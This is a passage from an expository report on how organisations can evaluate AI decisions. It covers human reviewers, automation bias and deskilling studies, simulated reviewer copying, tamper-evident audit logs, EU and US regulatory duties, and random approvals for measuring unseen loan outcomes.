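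Warnings about particular outputs can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the trial tested both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. Half of the recommendations were wrong, compared with 4% of drafts at the desk, where most warnings might be false alarms. The light will also wrongly show green if the three models share an error.

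An organisation could measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as the trials did. Suppose the desk adds 50 drafts with known errors to a supervisor's monthly work and she catches 30. Her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 72%. The desk would have to keep the planted drafts from reaching customers, and the errors would have to resemble real ones, since obvious mistakes would inflate her catch rate. The desk should tell supervisors about the practice, or they may reasonably see it as a trap. The trials tested physicians on only a few cases, so they don't show whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert for months.

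Reviewers also need protected time. If the desk has only 150 hours a month for review, its supervisor can check 3,000 drafts properly or skim all 10,000. Properly checking the riskiest drafts and a random sample of the rest would probably prevent more harm than skimming everything, and the desk would know which replies nobody had checked. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a person reviewing them.

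Finally, a reviewer needs the power to stop the system as well as reject single outputs. If a supervisor finds the same warranty error in ten drafts, she should be able to suspend all warranty replies until somebody fixes the cause. Rejecting a draft should also be easy. Given what Beck and colleagues found about the effort of corrections, the desk could let her reject it with one click and pass the rewriting to a colleague.

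## How does the choice of evaluator affect what an organisation learns?

When somebody finds a mistake in an AI decision, the reviewer, the unit that does the work, the provider or the model may improve. Suppose the service desk's AI keeps confusing two warranty schemes. A supervisor who works out why will understand the schemes better, and if she rewrites the reference documents, her colleagues benefit too. If the desk only sends corrected drafts to the provider, the next version of the model may improve for all the provider's customers, but nobody at the desk learns what was wrong. If an AI judge rejects the draft and the model rewrites it, the customer gets a correct reply but no person learns anything.

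This may not matter to the desk while the AI works well. But the desk will need people who understand warranties when the schemes change, the AI fails, or someone has to write the judge's rubric.

### Does machine learning narrow an organisation's experience?

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that replacing people's decisions with machine learning can worsen an organisation's "myopia of learning", a tendency to favour what works here and now over what might work later or elsewhere. People deal directly with their surroundings, reason about why things happen, and develop different ways of doing the same work. Machine learning is much faster, but it relies on statistical analysis. Replacing people with it could therefore worsen the myopia by leaving the organisation with fewer different routines and less knowledge of the causes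 and circumstances behind the ones it keeps.

This could happen at the lender. Before it had an AI system, one loan officer might have phoned employers, another might have studied bank statements, and a third might have approved seasonal workers whom the others declined. The third officer's loans would have shown whether seasonal workers repay. A single model applies one policy to every applicant, so if it declines seasonal workers, the lender stops getting evidence about whether they repay. Once the third officer leaves, there may be nobody who remembers why she approved them.

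This is a theory rather than a measured effect, and Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that some circumstances weaken the risk while others strengthen it. The amount of substitution probably matters, since a lender that still leaves some applications to loan officers keeps some of its variety. Losing variety also matters only if the variety was useful. If two officers treated identical applicants differently because one was tired, the lender loses nothing by removing that difference.

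*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises more encouraging results from simulations that Sturm and colleagues published in 2021. Machine-learning systems helped the simulated organisations find new directions, so people had less need to explore unusual ideas themselves. People's adjustments to the systems were mostly beneficial, though they could be harmful under certain conditions. Relying on what the systems had learned could help an organisation in a turbulent environment, but only if it invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with people.

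The two accounts partly describe different situations. Balasubramanian and colleagues worry about organisations that replace human decision-makers, while the simulated organisations kept people who went on learning. The remaining disagreement is over whether machines reduce exploration or do some of it themselves. A model that suggests a trial of loans to seasonal workers would add to the lender's experience, whereas one that only applies a cut-off score would narrow it. Neither a theory nor a simulation can show which effect is more common.

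*The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which traders worked alongside a machine-learning system. It reports that the group outperformed both the people and the system trading alone, apparently because each learned from the other. But traders usually find out quickly whether a trade made money, while the lender waits a year to find out how a loan turned out, so its staff and its model can learn much less from each other.

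### What people learn from an AI adviser

People may learn a task less well if an AI helps them from the start. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in an online experiment with 291 people in Britain, reported in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. Each participant made 60 investment decisions with tips from four fictional experts, whose reliability they had to work out. For the first 30 decisions, about half also saw predictions from a model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the model without warning.

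| Participants | Best choices in the first 30 decisions | Best choices in the last 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Both groups saw the result of every decision, so missing feedback can't explain why the first group did worse later. Participants with the model followed it more over time and became less likely to overrule it when it was wrong. They seem to have relied on it instead of working out which experts to trust.

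The loss was small and mostly temporary, falling from nearly five percentage points just after the researchers removed the model to one or two by the end. Over the whole experiment, participants who had used the model still made more good choices than the others (66.8% compared with 62.7%). An organisation might reasonably accept that trade-off if it rarely loses access to its AI and can tolerate a few poor decisions when it does.

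Seeing the model fail early may help people keep learning. Participants who saw the model's first prediction turn out wrong later made the best choice 65.4% of the time without the model, compared with 61.4% for other participants who had used it. But this group contained only about 18 people, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Giving advice less often may also help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 defendants and always gave an estimate before seeing any advice. Some then saw an algorithm's estimate every time, while others saw it only when a second model predicted that it would be more accurate than their own. The score in the table is one minus the average squared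 error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the second model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The last arrangement is a theoretical limit, because it requires knowing in advance what each defendant will do. The realistic form of selective advice beat constant advice by only 0.011. The task was also so hard that answering "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78. Selective advice had a clearer lead in the average size of errors, with 0.38 compared with 0.42 for constant advice.

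The workers in Noti and Chen's study never found out what the defendants had done, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback. Their own first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's, but became only slightly more accurate when checked against what had happened. Similarly, a new supervisor at the desk who sees an AI judge's verdicts but never the customers' later complaints could learn what the judge rates highly, which may differ from what helps customers.

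Constant advice also led workers to almost stop giving estimates of zero risk, which the algorithm never gave. Workers without advice gave a zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and these were more accurate than their average estimate. Workers who received selective advice still gave a zero 11.0% of the time. The workers weren't judges and the experiment was short, but imitation of this kind would make human reviewers less useful as a check on an AI.

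### Can experienced people lose their skills?

Bauer and colleagues studied people learning a new task, but a study of Polish doctors suggests that experienced people can also get worse at working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four clinics that introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. A trial switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced.

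The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before they had used AI. After they had started using AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

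The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Every doctor in it started using AI, so there is no comparison group of doctors who worked without it over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences between the patients could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

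It is unclear how much harm the fall did. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but the doctors found only about 90 overall, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study also does not separate lost skill from reduced attention. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, but they may have searched less carefully once they were used to the AI's help.

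A clinic that used AI for every examination would not have seen the fall in detection without AI. Its overall detection rate might even have risen, since Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. An organisation can check for a similar fall by having staff do a small random share of cases without AI and comparing their results from year to year.

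Managers may not check whether staff are losing skills, because the work still arrives on time. Rohde (2026) calls this "capability masking" in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. Rohde argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that it has replaced the skill, and hire fewer people. The organisation then trains fewer beginners and eventually has too few experts. The paper presents no new data to support this argument, but a team that recruits no junior staff will have trouble finding experienced supervisors later.

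### How long should past results count?

An organisation also has to decide how much weight to give old evaluations. Wang (2026) simulated this choice in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, using a team that does two equally common kinds of task and can organise its work in three ways.

| Way of working | Errors on the first kind of task | Errors on the second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
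| Standard | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Broad | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Specialised | 8% | 46% | 27% |

An evaluator that checked only the first kind of task would choose the specialised way, which is the worst overall. In the results below, teams checked both kinds equally. In each of 48 rounds, a team checked a sample of outputs from all three ways of working, chose the one that looked best and used it for 4,096 tasks. Each completed task added 1 unit of value, each error subtracted 3, and production and checking subtracted about 0.04 per task. The broad way was therefore worth about 1 − (3 × 0.16) − 0.04 = 0.48 units per task.

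When nothing changed, keeping old results was clearly better. Teams that kept all their results averaged 0.480 per task, while those that discarded them after every round averaged 0.452. The teams that kept their results spent just as much on checking but almost always chose the best way of working.

In another version, the specialised way improved before round 25. Its error rate fell to 8% on both kinds of task, which made it the best choice.

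| Results the team kept | Average value, all 48 rounds | Average value, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| The current round and the eight before it | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| The current round only | 0.583 | 0.712 |

Teams that kept everything almost never switched, because 24 rounds of bad results outweighed the new good ones. To look better than the broad way, the specialised way needed an estimated error rate below 24% on the second kind of task. After k rounds of improved results, the estimate was:

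(24 × 46% + k × 8%) / (24 + k)

This takes 33 rounds to fall to 24%, but only 24 rounds remained. With the eight-round memory, the same calculation puts the switch after about six rounds. The lender could make this mistake after its provider replaces the scoring model, if the lender judges the new version mainly on several years of results from the old one.

Wang also examined teams that regularly reconsidered their method of evaluation. With the eight-round memory, these teams gained about 0.006 more per task than teams with a fixed method, but their trials of new methods had also given them useful results about the work. When the fixed teams received the same results, the advantage fell to 0.002, which could be chance. Changing methods helped teams that kept everything and hurt those that kept only the current round. If an organisation improves after changing its evaluator, the reason may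 be the fresh evidence produced by the change rather than the new evaluator's better judgement.

### When reviewers copy each other

Organisations can also learn the wrong thing when reviewers see each other's answers. In Wang's second simulation, one AI agent proposed an answer and three others reviewed it. Each was right 90% of the time on its own, and on a tenth of the tasks they were all right or all wrong. The table shows the results when each reviewer had an 80% chance of copying the proposal instead of judging for itself.

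| Result | No copying | 80% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All three approve it when it is wrong | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| The majority decision is wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |

A manager who measured agreement would think review had improved, even though wrong decisions had nearly tripled. An organisation that sends only disagreements to a person would also send that person fewer of the errors. When the reviewers answered before seeing the proposal, the majority was wrong only 3.5% of the time.

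The records may not show why reviewers agree. Suppose one agent proposes an answer, another reviews it, and each is right 90% of the time on its own. If the reviewer never copies, but the two are always right or wrong together on 80% of tasks and independent on the rest, both will be wrong in (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 8.2% of cases. If their own judgements are independent, but the reviewer copies the proposal 80% of the time, both will be wrong in 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2% of cases. The two agents also disagree in 3.6% of cases either way, so the records look identical. Hiding the proposal from the reviewer would reduce the shared errors to 1% of cases if copying was the cause, but would make no difference if the agents have the same weaknesses.

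The organisation can tell these cases apart only if it records what each reviewer thought before seeing another answer. Wang looked at public records of three real software changes. The records showed who had reviewed the code and when, but not what the reviewers had read first.

Shared errors also affect where human judgement is most useful. Wang considered people who were wrong 20% of the time and cost four times as much as agents that were wrong 10% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, the most accurate arrangement within the budget was for one agent to propose an answer and six others to review it separately. If the agents always made the same errors, seven of them were no better than one. In that case, it was better for a person to propose an answer, an agent to judge the case separately and a second person to settle disagreements. This arrangement was wrong 7.2% of the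 time, compared with 10% for the agents alone, even though each person was less accurate than an agent.

Finding the best arrangement can cost more than it saves. In a simulated setting with heavy copying, teams paid to record reviewers' judgements both before and after they saw other answers. These teams made wrong decisions 1.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a fixed panel of agents reviewing separately. But after paying for the extra recording, they earned 0.861 per task, while the fixed panel earned 0.871. The recording reduced errors in all six settings but covered its cost in only one, where people were more accurate than usual. Unlike these teams, a real organisation could stop paying for the recording once it had a clear answer.

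All of these results depend on numbers that Wang, who works for CataX AI, chose for the simulations. The results show how copying and outdated evidence can mislead an organisation, but not how large the effect would be at a real lender.

### Auditing as a new job

Some organisations have made checking an algorithm part of people's jobs. Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed an organisation in the international maritime trade for two years while it introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. The organisation needed new roles to make the algorithm more accurate, so the algorithm didn't simply replace people. Staff produced their own ground truth and compared the algorithm's output with it, work that Grønsund and Aanestad call auditing. Staff also altered the algorithm and how the organisation collected its data.

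This job differs from approving outputs because the auditor has to work out the right answer herself. At the desk, she might take a random sample of customer messages each month, determine the correct answers from order records and company policy, and only then read the AI's replies. She would then keep using her own knowledge. If she could also change the AI's instructions, the desk would benefit from what she found.

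An auditor who also changes the system is partly checking her own work. An outside auditor is more independent, but takes much of what she has learned with her when the contract ends. The desk could have its own auditor do the monthly work and ask an outsider to check a few of the internal auditor's cases once a year.

### The five arrangements compared

None of these studies tested all five arrangements together, so the entries below are inferences from evidence about separate arrangements. The time estimates use the desk's figure of three minutes for a careful check.

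| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Who learns | What is lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | Slips and contradictions within an output | Usually nobody; the model only if somebody uses the results to change it | Staff don't see the mistakes or practise finding them | Seconds of computing per case |
| AI judge | Faults that its rubric covers and that it doesn't share with the system | Whoever maintains the rubric, and the provider if it receives the results | Staff practice, and any warning about shared errors | Low per case, plus human checks of the judge |
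| Human supervisor | Errors that require practical knowledge or information outside the file | The supervisor, and the unit if she passes on the reasons | Independent judgement, if she always sees the AI's answer first | 500 hours a month to check every reply |
| Independent auditor | Patterns across many cases | The auditor, and managers who act on the findings | Detail about single cases, and knowledge that leaves with an outsider | Five hours to check 100 replies, plus fees and analysis |
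| Affected person | Mistakes about her own circumstances, and harm that appears later | Complaints staff, and the unit if it links complaints to decisions | Errors that people don't notice or report | Low for the organisation until somebody complains; the person bears the harm and effort |

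## What must an audit log contain, and who has to keep it?

An audit log must let someone who wasn't there work out what the system received, what it produced, what people did with the result, and which later outcome goes with the decision. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to build in automatic logging. American bank supervisors have published non-binding guidance on records and outcomes.

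### One loan decision, field by field

Suppose the lender's system recommends a loan of $8,000 and a loan officer raises it to $10,000. The table lists each field the lender should record and a question the lender couldn't answer without it.

| Field | Example | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Application 20931 | Which entries, letters and complaints concern this applicant? |
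| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 | Did the decision come before or after a change to the system? |
| Model and prompt version | Scoring model 4.2, document-reading prompt 17 | Which other decisions may share the same fault? |
| Inputs and retrieved material | Application form, bank statements, credit report, lending policy of 1 March | Did the system reason badly, or did it have the wrong facts? |
| Output | Approve $8,000 | What did the system recommend before anybody changed it? |
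| Score | 6% risk of default | Do about six in 100 such borrowers default? |
| Action taken | Paid $10,000 on 14 March | What did the applicant actually receive? |
| Reviewer | Officer 27, from 10:50 to 10:58 | Who checked this, and for how long? |
| Override and reason | Raised the amount because a new contract shows a higher salary | Did the officer know something the model didn't? |
| Outcome key | Loan account 55127 | Did the borrower repay? |

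The output and the action need separate fields, so that nobody later blames the model for the loan officer's change.

The lender should keep a copy of the material the system used rather than a link to it, because the linked material may change. If somebody edits the lending policy in April, an investigator who follows the link in May will read the wrong version. The lender should also store the output, because generative AI can give different answers to the same input, so running the system again may not reproduce it.

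An auditor can learn little about how a reviewer reached her decision from a name and a time, and the software records that Wang examined had this gap. The lender should therefore log whether the officer had seen the score before she decided, and her own estimate if she made one beforehand.

The 4,000 applicants whom the lender declines each month have no loan account. Their log entries should say so, because an empty field could also mean a broken link. If the lender approves or checks some cases at random, it should also record each case's chance of selection, which it will need to estimate the outcomes it doesn't see.

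### Recording changes to the system

Individual decisions often go wrong because of an earlier event, such as a prompt change or a test that somebody agreed to skip. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers the whole life of a system, from choosing a model to handling incidents.

They give the example of a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the product doesn't suit his income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, which prompt and settings it used, which customers had access, who had approved this, and whether anybody had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is scattered across software tools, configuration files and emails.

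The proposed design has three layers. The first captures events from people and from software, such as a change to the serving configuration. The second stores them in order in a file that accepts only additions. The third lets an auditor search the file, check that nobody has altered it, and compare two versions of a system.

Each event has an identifier, a time, the system and person or program involved, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also has space for details, codes that reveal tampering, and an optional digital signature. The core format has no separate field for a loan application or its outcome, so the lender would have to put them in the details or extend the format with its own required fields, which the design allows.

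The log also records human decisions about the system. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. Each entry names the responsible person and gives the reasons, scope and conditions. If a manager lets the lender postpone a test until the end of June, the waiver will show that nobody had permission to run the untested model in July.

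In a second example, a hospital finds delays in following up abnormal test results after doctors start using AI to draft their notes. Investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any changes. The service desk could answer the same question about its supervisors if it kept both the AI's draft and the reply the customer received.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that implements part of the design, showing that it is technically feasible. They leave to future research how auditors use such logs and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

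### Agents that take many steps

An agent may take a dozen steps across several companies' systems before a customer sees any result. Suppose the lender's agent fetches a credit report, asks a payroll service to confirm the applicant's job, reads her bank statements, calls the scoring model and writes to her. If the payroll service returns the record of another person with the same name, the agent can do everything else correctly and still reach the wrong decision. An investigator couldn't trace the error to that step from a log that held only the application and the letter.

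Each step in a case needs its own log entry, with the shared case identifier, its place in the sequence, the step that triggered it, the outside system it used and what that system returned. The sequence matters because two systems' clocks can differ by a few seconds, enough to make a payment appear to precede its approval. The system that carries out an action should also record it independently, because an agent's own summary may be wrong about what the agent did.

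At twelve steps per application, the lender would produce 120,000 entries a month. The entries are useful only if somebody can match them across systems, which Ojewale and colleagues note requires compatible formats. If the companies refuse to share their full logs, the payroll service could give the lender a signed reference to its own entry, with a few harmless details such as its software version. An auditor could then confirm that the two records belong together without seeing the rest of the payroll data.

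An agent's log should also include the limits on its authority. If the log shows that the agent paid out $10,000 but not how much it could pay without approval, a reader can't tell from the log whether the agent broke a rule.

American regulators have started asking banks how they monitor and approve AI agents' actions, and whether they can clearly track and audit the agents' decisions, according to two unnamed people cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The questions came from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. All three declined to comment.

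### How a log reveals tampering

A loan officer who has made an embarrassing override might want to change the record afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues make such changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash depends on both its own content and the hash before it:

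hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. In a toy version of the chain, that value is 1. For each entry, the toy version multiplies the loan amount in thousands of dollars by 17, adds 31 times the previous code, and keeps the last three digits as the new code. The last column shows what happens if somebody changes the first loan from $10,000 to $8,000.

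| Entry | Loan | Stored code | Recalculated code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 201 | 167 |
| 2 | $8,000 | 367 | 313 |
| 3 | $12,000 | 581 | 907 |

An auditor checks the log by recalculating every code from the beginning and comparing it with the stored one. The first mismatch is at entry 1. If the officer also replaces the stored code 201 with 167, the first mismatch moves to entry 2, because entry 2's code was calculated from 201. She would have to replace every later code to hide the change.

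The toy function has only 1,000 possible codes, so different entries will often share one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function with 2<sup>256</sup> possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 code.

A hash chain alone doesn't prevent tampering by somebody who controls the whole file, because they can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes. They can also delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that replaying the chain would reveal such a deletion, but it does so only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end. The lender could solve both problems by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every night, because any later change to the entries it covers would produce a mismatch with the auditor's copy. The design allows for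 something similar, through outside timestamping services and a separate digital signature for each writer.

Even with these protections, the chain can't show that an entry was true when written, or that every event has an entry. If the officer invents a reason for her override, the chain will preserve it like any other entry.

### Why a log is not feedback

A log records what a system and its users did, but seldom whether those actions were right. The desk could log all 10,000 replies each month and still not know about the 400 wrong ones, because a wrong reply leaves the same kind of entry as a right one. Logging software covers only one step of the feedback loop.

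A log also can't establish why something happened. If the desk changes a prompt on Monday and complaints rise on Tuesday, the log shows the order of events, but a delivery strike could have caused the rise. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in their mortgage example the bank still has to interview staff. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) treats logs as one kind of audit evidence alongside test results, monitoring and documentation.

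Logs are most useful once an organisation has found an error another way. Suppose a customer complains that the desk quoted an old returns policy. Staff check the log, see that the system retrieved last year's policy document, and find 60 other replies that used it. They can then correct all 61 replies instead of only the one the customer complained about. Counts from a log, such as the number of overrides each week, can also trigger alarms, although an unusual count doesn't necessarily mean there was an error.

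### Reasons to log less

Storage needs give the lender little reason to keep fewer records. At five megabytes of documents per application, it would need 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 a year, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Storage is a bigger problem for a provider with millions of users, and may be for a company whose agents produce long transcripts. Most organisations will probably spend more on staff time to keep the log secure and searchable than on storage.

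Privacy is a better reason. The lender's log would put payslips, bank statements and perhaps explanations of an illness or divorce in one place. It would also show how long each officer spent on each file, which a manager could use to pressure staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal content, removing sensitive details and recording who looks at the log. They also warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers or users.

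But evaluators often need the content that intrudes on privacy. The desk can't judge a reply without the customer's question. One compromise is to keep times, versions, decisions and hashes in the permanent chain, and the documents in a separate store with stricter access. The lender could later delete a payslip without breaking the chain, and until then it could check the payslip against its hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. However, hashes don't reliably hide short pieces of information. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match.

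The lender also has to keep the documents until the outcome is known, so deleting them after six months would be too soon. The desk may need to keep its replies about warranties for several years.

Companies also have a legal reason to record little, because a log can become evidence against them. If the desk's records show that a supervisor approved 400 drafts in an hour, a lawyer could use them to argue that nobody had properly checked the customer's case. But deleting records, or never keeping them, doesn't remove the liability. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's advice to banks, points out that using AI doesn't change a bank's existing legal obligations. It adds that banks may have to give evidence of the human oversight they rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help. A company with good oversight therefore has more to gain from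 its log than one whose reviewers approve everything.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists credit scoring as a high-risk domain, along with recruitment, education and insurance. If the lender operates in the EU, these requirements probably apply to its system. They probably don't apply to a desk that answers questions about refunds and warranties.

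Ojewale and colleagues summarise Article 12, on record-keeping, as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated as intended and met its obligations. Providers must also prepare technical documentation (Article 11), give deployers the information they need (Article 13) and make human oversight possible (Article 14). These duties start in two stages, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Owotogbe and colleagues report that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

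A company can become a provider without training a model. If the lender builds its own loan system around another company's general-purpose model, it is a "downstream provider" under the Act and is ultimately responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. If it buys a finished loan system, the seller is normally the provider and the lender is the deployer.

Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined the first situation for a recruitment system and found that a downstream provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. A lender in this position can log every request and answer, but not changes inside the model that nobody tells it about.

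Deployers need records as well. Article 86 gives people subject to high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. If a declined applicant asks for one, the lender will struggle to answer without the inputs, the score and the reviewer's reasons. A lender that buys its system should therefore settle in the contract who stores the log, for how long, and whether the lender can take the records if it changes supplier.

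### What American bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors revised their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version, and the OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes outcomes analysis, which it defines as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. If errors are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. This also applies to models that a bank buys, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret. A lender can do this analysis only if its log contains both the score and an identifier that links it to the repayment record. Even then, the analysis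 is limited to approved applicants because rejected applicants have no repayment record, a problem known as selective labels.

The guidance describes this as sound practice rather than a requirement. Under it, supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. At $20,000 each, the lender's 72,000 loans a year would total $1.44 billion, so even if it is a bank, it may well be below that size. The guidance can still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many models or very complex ones.

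The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it would cover a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI system that drafts replies to its customers. The OCC addressed these systems on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers both credit decisions and customer service.

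National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions among the practices banks should consider. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework also states that one round of testing may not be enough when prompts, model updates or changes by outside suppliers can alter a system's behaviour. A bank that logs its versions can at least tell which decisions came after the last test.

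The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It is still a sensible guide to how much to log, because it bases the strength of controls on the potential consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the desk should keep fuller records of a basic program that issues refunds than of a powerful model that summarises meetings.

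## How can an organisation measure outcomes it does not see?

An organisation can measure unseen outcomes by uncovering a small number of them and estimating the rest from those. The lender can lend to a few people its system would have declined, and the service desk can have somebody carefully check a few hundred replies. The estimate is sound only if the organisation knows what chance each case had of being chosen. Complaints and appeals don't meet this condition, because people decide for themselves whether to make them.

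### Approving some applicants at random

Suppose the lender gives loans to 2% of the applicants its system would decline, and picks them by lottery. That makes 80 extra loans a month. If 60 of the 80 borrowers repay, the lender can estimate that 75% of all the applicants it declines would have repaid. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 80) ≈ 0.095

The estimate is therefore 75%, give or take 9.5 points. Before the random approvals, the lender knew only that its accuracy was between 57% and 97%, because of selective labels. One month of random approvals narrows that range to about 63% to 71%. After a year, with 960 random approvals and the same repayment rate, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the range narrows to about 66% to 68%. The lender still has to wait twelve months for each loan's result.

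The method assumes that the lottery alone decides who gets the extra loans. If a loan officer can remove applicants she dislikes, the results describe only the ones she kept. The extra borrowers must also get the usual terms, since a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults. The margin of error assumes that defaults are unrelated, so it would be too small if a recession hit many borrowers at once.

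The cost is modest. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four, as before, the 60 repayments earn 60 units and the 20 defaults lose 80. The lender loses 20 units a month, compared with the 4,500 it makes on its ordinary loans, and learns whether it should be declining these people. It breaks even if 80% of them repay, a rate that is within the range from one month's results but outside the range from a year's.

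Applicants don't all need the same chance. The lender could approve 5% of the 1,000 closest to its cut-off and 1% of the other 3,000, which still makes 80 loans. Each borrower near the cut-off then stands for 20 applicants, and each of the others stands for 100. If 45 of the 50 near the cut-off repay and 21 of the other 30 do, the estimate is:

(45 × 20 + 21 × 100) / 4,000 = 75%

The lender now also has some evidence that applicants near the cut-off are worth lending to, because 90% of them repaid. The extra loans make a small profit of 10 units. But the margin of error for the whole group widens from 9.5 points to 12.5, because the lender has only 30 results for the 3,000 applicants further from the cut-off.

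Wei (2020) studied when such loans are worthwhile in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, using a simplified model in which every applicant has the same unknown chance of repaying. A loan that loses money on average can still be worth making if its result might lead to many profitable loans later. The best policy is therefore lenient at first and stricter as results accumulate. A lender that values profit now more than profit later may eventually stop lending to a group with poor results, but one that wants the best average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of approval. The model leaves out that real applicants change over time, and because they do, a group that repaid badly three years ago may be worth reassessing.

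### When a lottery would harm people

The harm to borrowers is harder to justify than the cost to the lender. About 20 of the 80 will default each month, and a default can damage a person's credit record. But all 80 asked for the loans, and about 60 will repay loans they would otherwise have been refused. The lender could leave anyone who clearly can't afford the repayments out of the lottery, but it would then learn nothing about those people. If it left out 1,000 people, the range for its accuracy would be at least 10 points wide, however long the lottery ran.

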